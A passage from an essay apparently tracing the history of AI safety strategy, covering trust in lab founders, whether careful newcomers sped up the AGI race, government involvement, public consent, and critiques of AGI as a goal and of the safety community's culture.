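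Even if the operators are trustworthy, outsiders can't easily tell. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, points out that the safety community's strategies tend to increase the community's own power. This doesn't make its members selfish or the strategies wrong, but people who want power for good reasons often act like people who want it for themselves, so an observer has little reason to believe either group's stated motives.

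Sincere founders later distrusted one another, lost control to people they hadn't chosen, or changed their minds when money ran short. Trust in founders' good intentions is the clearest example in this section of an unexamined assumption. People objected to it from 2003 onwards, but each new group of founders relied on it again.

### That a careful newcomer would not speed up the race

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each joined the race with founders who were worried about AGI. Safety thinkers argued about whether this was wise from at least 2015, when Alexander criticised OpenAI, and by 2023 Anthropic had published a long defence of its decision. The later companies' decisions to join were therefore reasonably well debated. There is much less sign of debate in 2010, when people from the Singularity Institute's circle helped DeepMind's founders find investors.

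Dai's fifth argument concerns an earlier case, MIRI itself. In response, Byrnes distinguished MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI from its effort to tell people about superintelligence. He doubted that Hassabis had started DeepMind to beat MIRI, since Hassabis probably expected MIRI never to build anything powerful. Publicity might well have brought AGI sooner, but it also created the field of alignment, and Dai himself had asked for more publicity in 2004. Legg's case fits this distinction, because he was introduced to AGI by a talk Yudkowsky gave, not by MIRI's plan to build one. Another reader asked Dai for evidence that MIRI's plan had drawn attention and money away from people who wanted a pause, but the discussion contains no answer.

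Some outside critics blame the publicity too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, claimed in 2025 that people who warn about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In its view, describing AI as powerful enough to end the world makes investors want to own it and governments want to get it before their rivals. This probably happened to some extent, and Altman's first email to Musk is a good example. But the warnings are unlikely to have done as much as ChatGPT's success with customers, or the hundreds of billions of dollars that followed.

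People could have argued more precisely about how much safety progress would justify speeding up AI. In the exchange with Dai around 2013, Christiano said he would tentatively support something that sped up serious safety work twice as much as it sped up AI, and he thought a ratio of ten to one was a clear win. If a new laboratory brought AGI one year closer and serious safety work two years closer, researchers would gain a year. He had once been satisfied with a ratio of 1.1, which would gain them only about five weeks for each year that AGI came sooner, but Shulman persuaded him to ask for more.

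OpenAI and Anthropic could have made a rough estimate of this ratio before they started, but neither company's public case for joining the race includes one. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a study of the foundations that fund work on extreme AI risks, describes the tension between making AI safer and advancing it through the leading laboratories. People have known about this tension for years, but nobody has measured it.

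### That governments would stay away or could not learn

Safety thinkers argued about whether governments would stay out of AGI development. Shulman expected governments to race one another, and Tomasik thought they would confiscate any private project that looked important. The belief that governments couldn't learn enough to help got less scrutiny. Yudkowsky held it in 2001, 2003 and 2013, despite objections from Hibbard and later from Karnofsky and Amodei. None of them could settle the question, because hardly anyone had tried to teach a government about AGI. Foundations did little to change this, since an unusually large share of their spending on AI's gravest dangers went to technical rather than social problems.

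Critch's essay suggests that some people kept quiet because they thought governments could come to understand AGI but would draw the wrong conclusion. A leader who learned how powerful AGI might be could start an arms race. This is a better reason than contempt for politicians, but both led people to keep quiet.

When MIRI and others appealed to governments in 2023, politicians responded much faster than MIRI had expected. That counts against the belief, though it doesn't show that the same appeals would have worked ten years earlier, before politicians could try ChatGPT. Governments also came to want AI as well as fear it. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The people who had worried about drawing governments' attention to AI were partly right, but by staying quiet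 they lost years in which they could have explained the danger.

### That nobody had to ask the public

In 2000 Yudkowsky called the public's exclusion from his project "somewhat moot", and in 2015 Altman proposed that five rich people decide how to use AGI for the good of the world. Hibbard and later Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn objected that everyone would share a risk they had not agreed to. As far as the record shows, no developer changed its plans as a result.

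The closest thing to a defence was Yudkowsky's idea that a Friendly AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. This would give everybody a share in the result, but it would replace their actual agreement with the AI's estimate of what they would agree to. It would also give them no chance to refuse the risk of building the AI.

Byrnes's more practical defence is that if a project stops to ask the public, someone else will build AGI in the meantime, and the public still won't have had a say. This was convincing when people thought AGI would need only a few cheap computers, because nobody could have stopped all the projects that didn't ask. A developer now needs land, electricity, many advanced chips and usually several governments' permission. The public therefore has many ways to refuse, so asking it is no longer pointless. No large group of prominent people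 made "strong public buy-in" a condition for going ahead until the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025.

### Whether AGI should be the goal

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think that asking who should build AGI obscures the more basic question of whether AGI is a good goal. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they argued that AI companies and most safety thinkers had adopted this goal from a group of related ideologies without questioning it. They call the group TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many of these movements hope that technology will let people live far longer, merge with machines or settle other planets.

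Torres, who belonged to this community for ten years, argued in an interview for Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to build it. Torres's explanation is that the founders expected superintelligence to bring either utopia or extinction. Torres thinks hardly anyone would be discussing AGI today if these ideologies had never existed.

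The history of DeepMind and OpenAI supports the first part of this. The claim about what would have happened otherwise is harder to defend, because the scientists who founded AI research in the 1950s already hoped to reproduce every feature of human intelligence. A single label also covers people as different as Yudkowsky, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Altman, who is trying to build it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue containing the paper, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had called some of the issue's papers too generalising or too negative about the community. He thought the reviewers were trying to protect the community from criticism.

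Joy questioned the goal of building AGI in 2000, and Yudkowsky answered him at length in 2001. But Yudkowsky mostly argued that a ban would fail, and for the next twenty years few safety thinkers treated leaving AGI unbuilt as a serious option. Dai looked for any statement by MIRI, from the years when it hoped to build AGI, that ideally nobody should build it, and found none. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that the goal went largely unquestioned for most of the period, although MIRI and Grace had changed their minds before the paper came out.

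AI Now makes a related criticism, which doesn't depend on where the goal came from. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people use it to justify almost any harm. If AGI will solve climate change, for example, they can excuse the emissions from training it in data centres. AI Now also said that the models of the time were shallow, and that 76% of the AI researchers in a survey thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved so much since then that this part of the case looks weak. But a goal can be bad even if it is within reach, so this progress doesn't weaken the rest of the criticism.

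Jenna Burrell, the issue's other editor, told Hendrix that the critics wanted engineers to build AI for particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease, because a system with one job is much easier to understand and control. The critics didn't want to offer a rival utopia, she said. A year later Aguirre, who comes from the safety side, made a similar proposal to build powerful tools instead of AGI, though the two groups worry about different harms.

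### Why the objections had so little effect

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* offers a social explanation. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety. The study examines four places where the community produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography, which observes how a group behaves.

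In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described a community whose members often come from computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy and have read the same few books. They post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's work. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors had taken Bankman-Fried's money to get out of a semester's teaching and had not looked into why he was offering it. She also kept meeting people who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

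That remark helps explain how an assumption can survive when many people privately doubt it. A newcomer who likes the people and needs a grant has little reason to start by attacking the plan. But the study describes how the community holds together, and doesn't compare it with other fields or follow particular beliefs to see why they lasted. Plenty of scientific fields also have shared books, a few large funders and members who like one another. When somebody posted the paper on LessWrong, the first person to respond said its introduction was hard to read and had no clear main point, but didn't address its argument.

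The safety community was at least partly open to criticism. Hibbard, Dai, Critch and Grace published their objections where safety thinkers would read them, and leading figures often replied within hours or days. However, the objections seldom changed anyone's plans.

Dai's more specific explanation is that MIRI and its supporters argued against his points to defend MIRI's plan, so those points never became part of what people on LessWrong took for granted. When OpenAI and Anthropic came along, critics who could have said that no small group should have this power mostly said that alignment was too hard. His explanation would be difficult to prove, but it fits what happened at MIRI. By 2025, mainly because their technical research had failed, MIRI's leaders wanted to warn the public and make humans more intelligent before anyone built superintelligence, which is close to what Dai had suggested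 in 2004.
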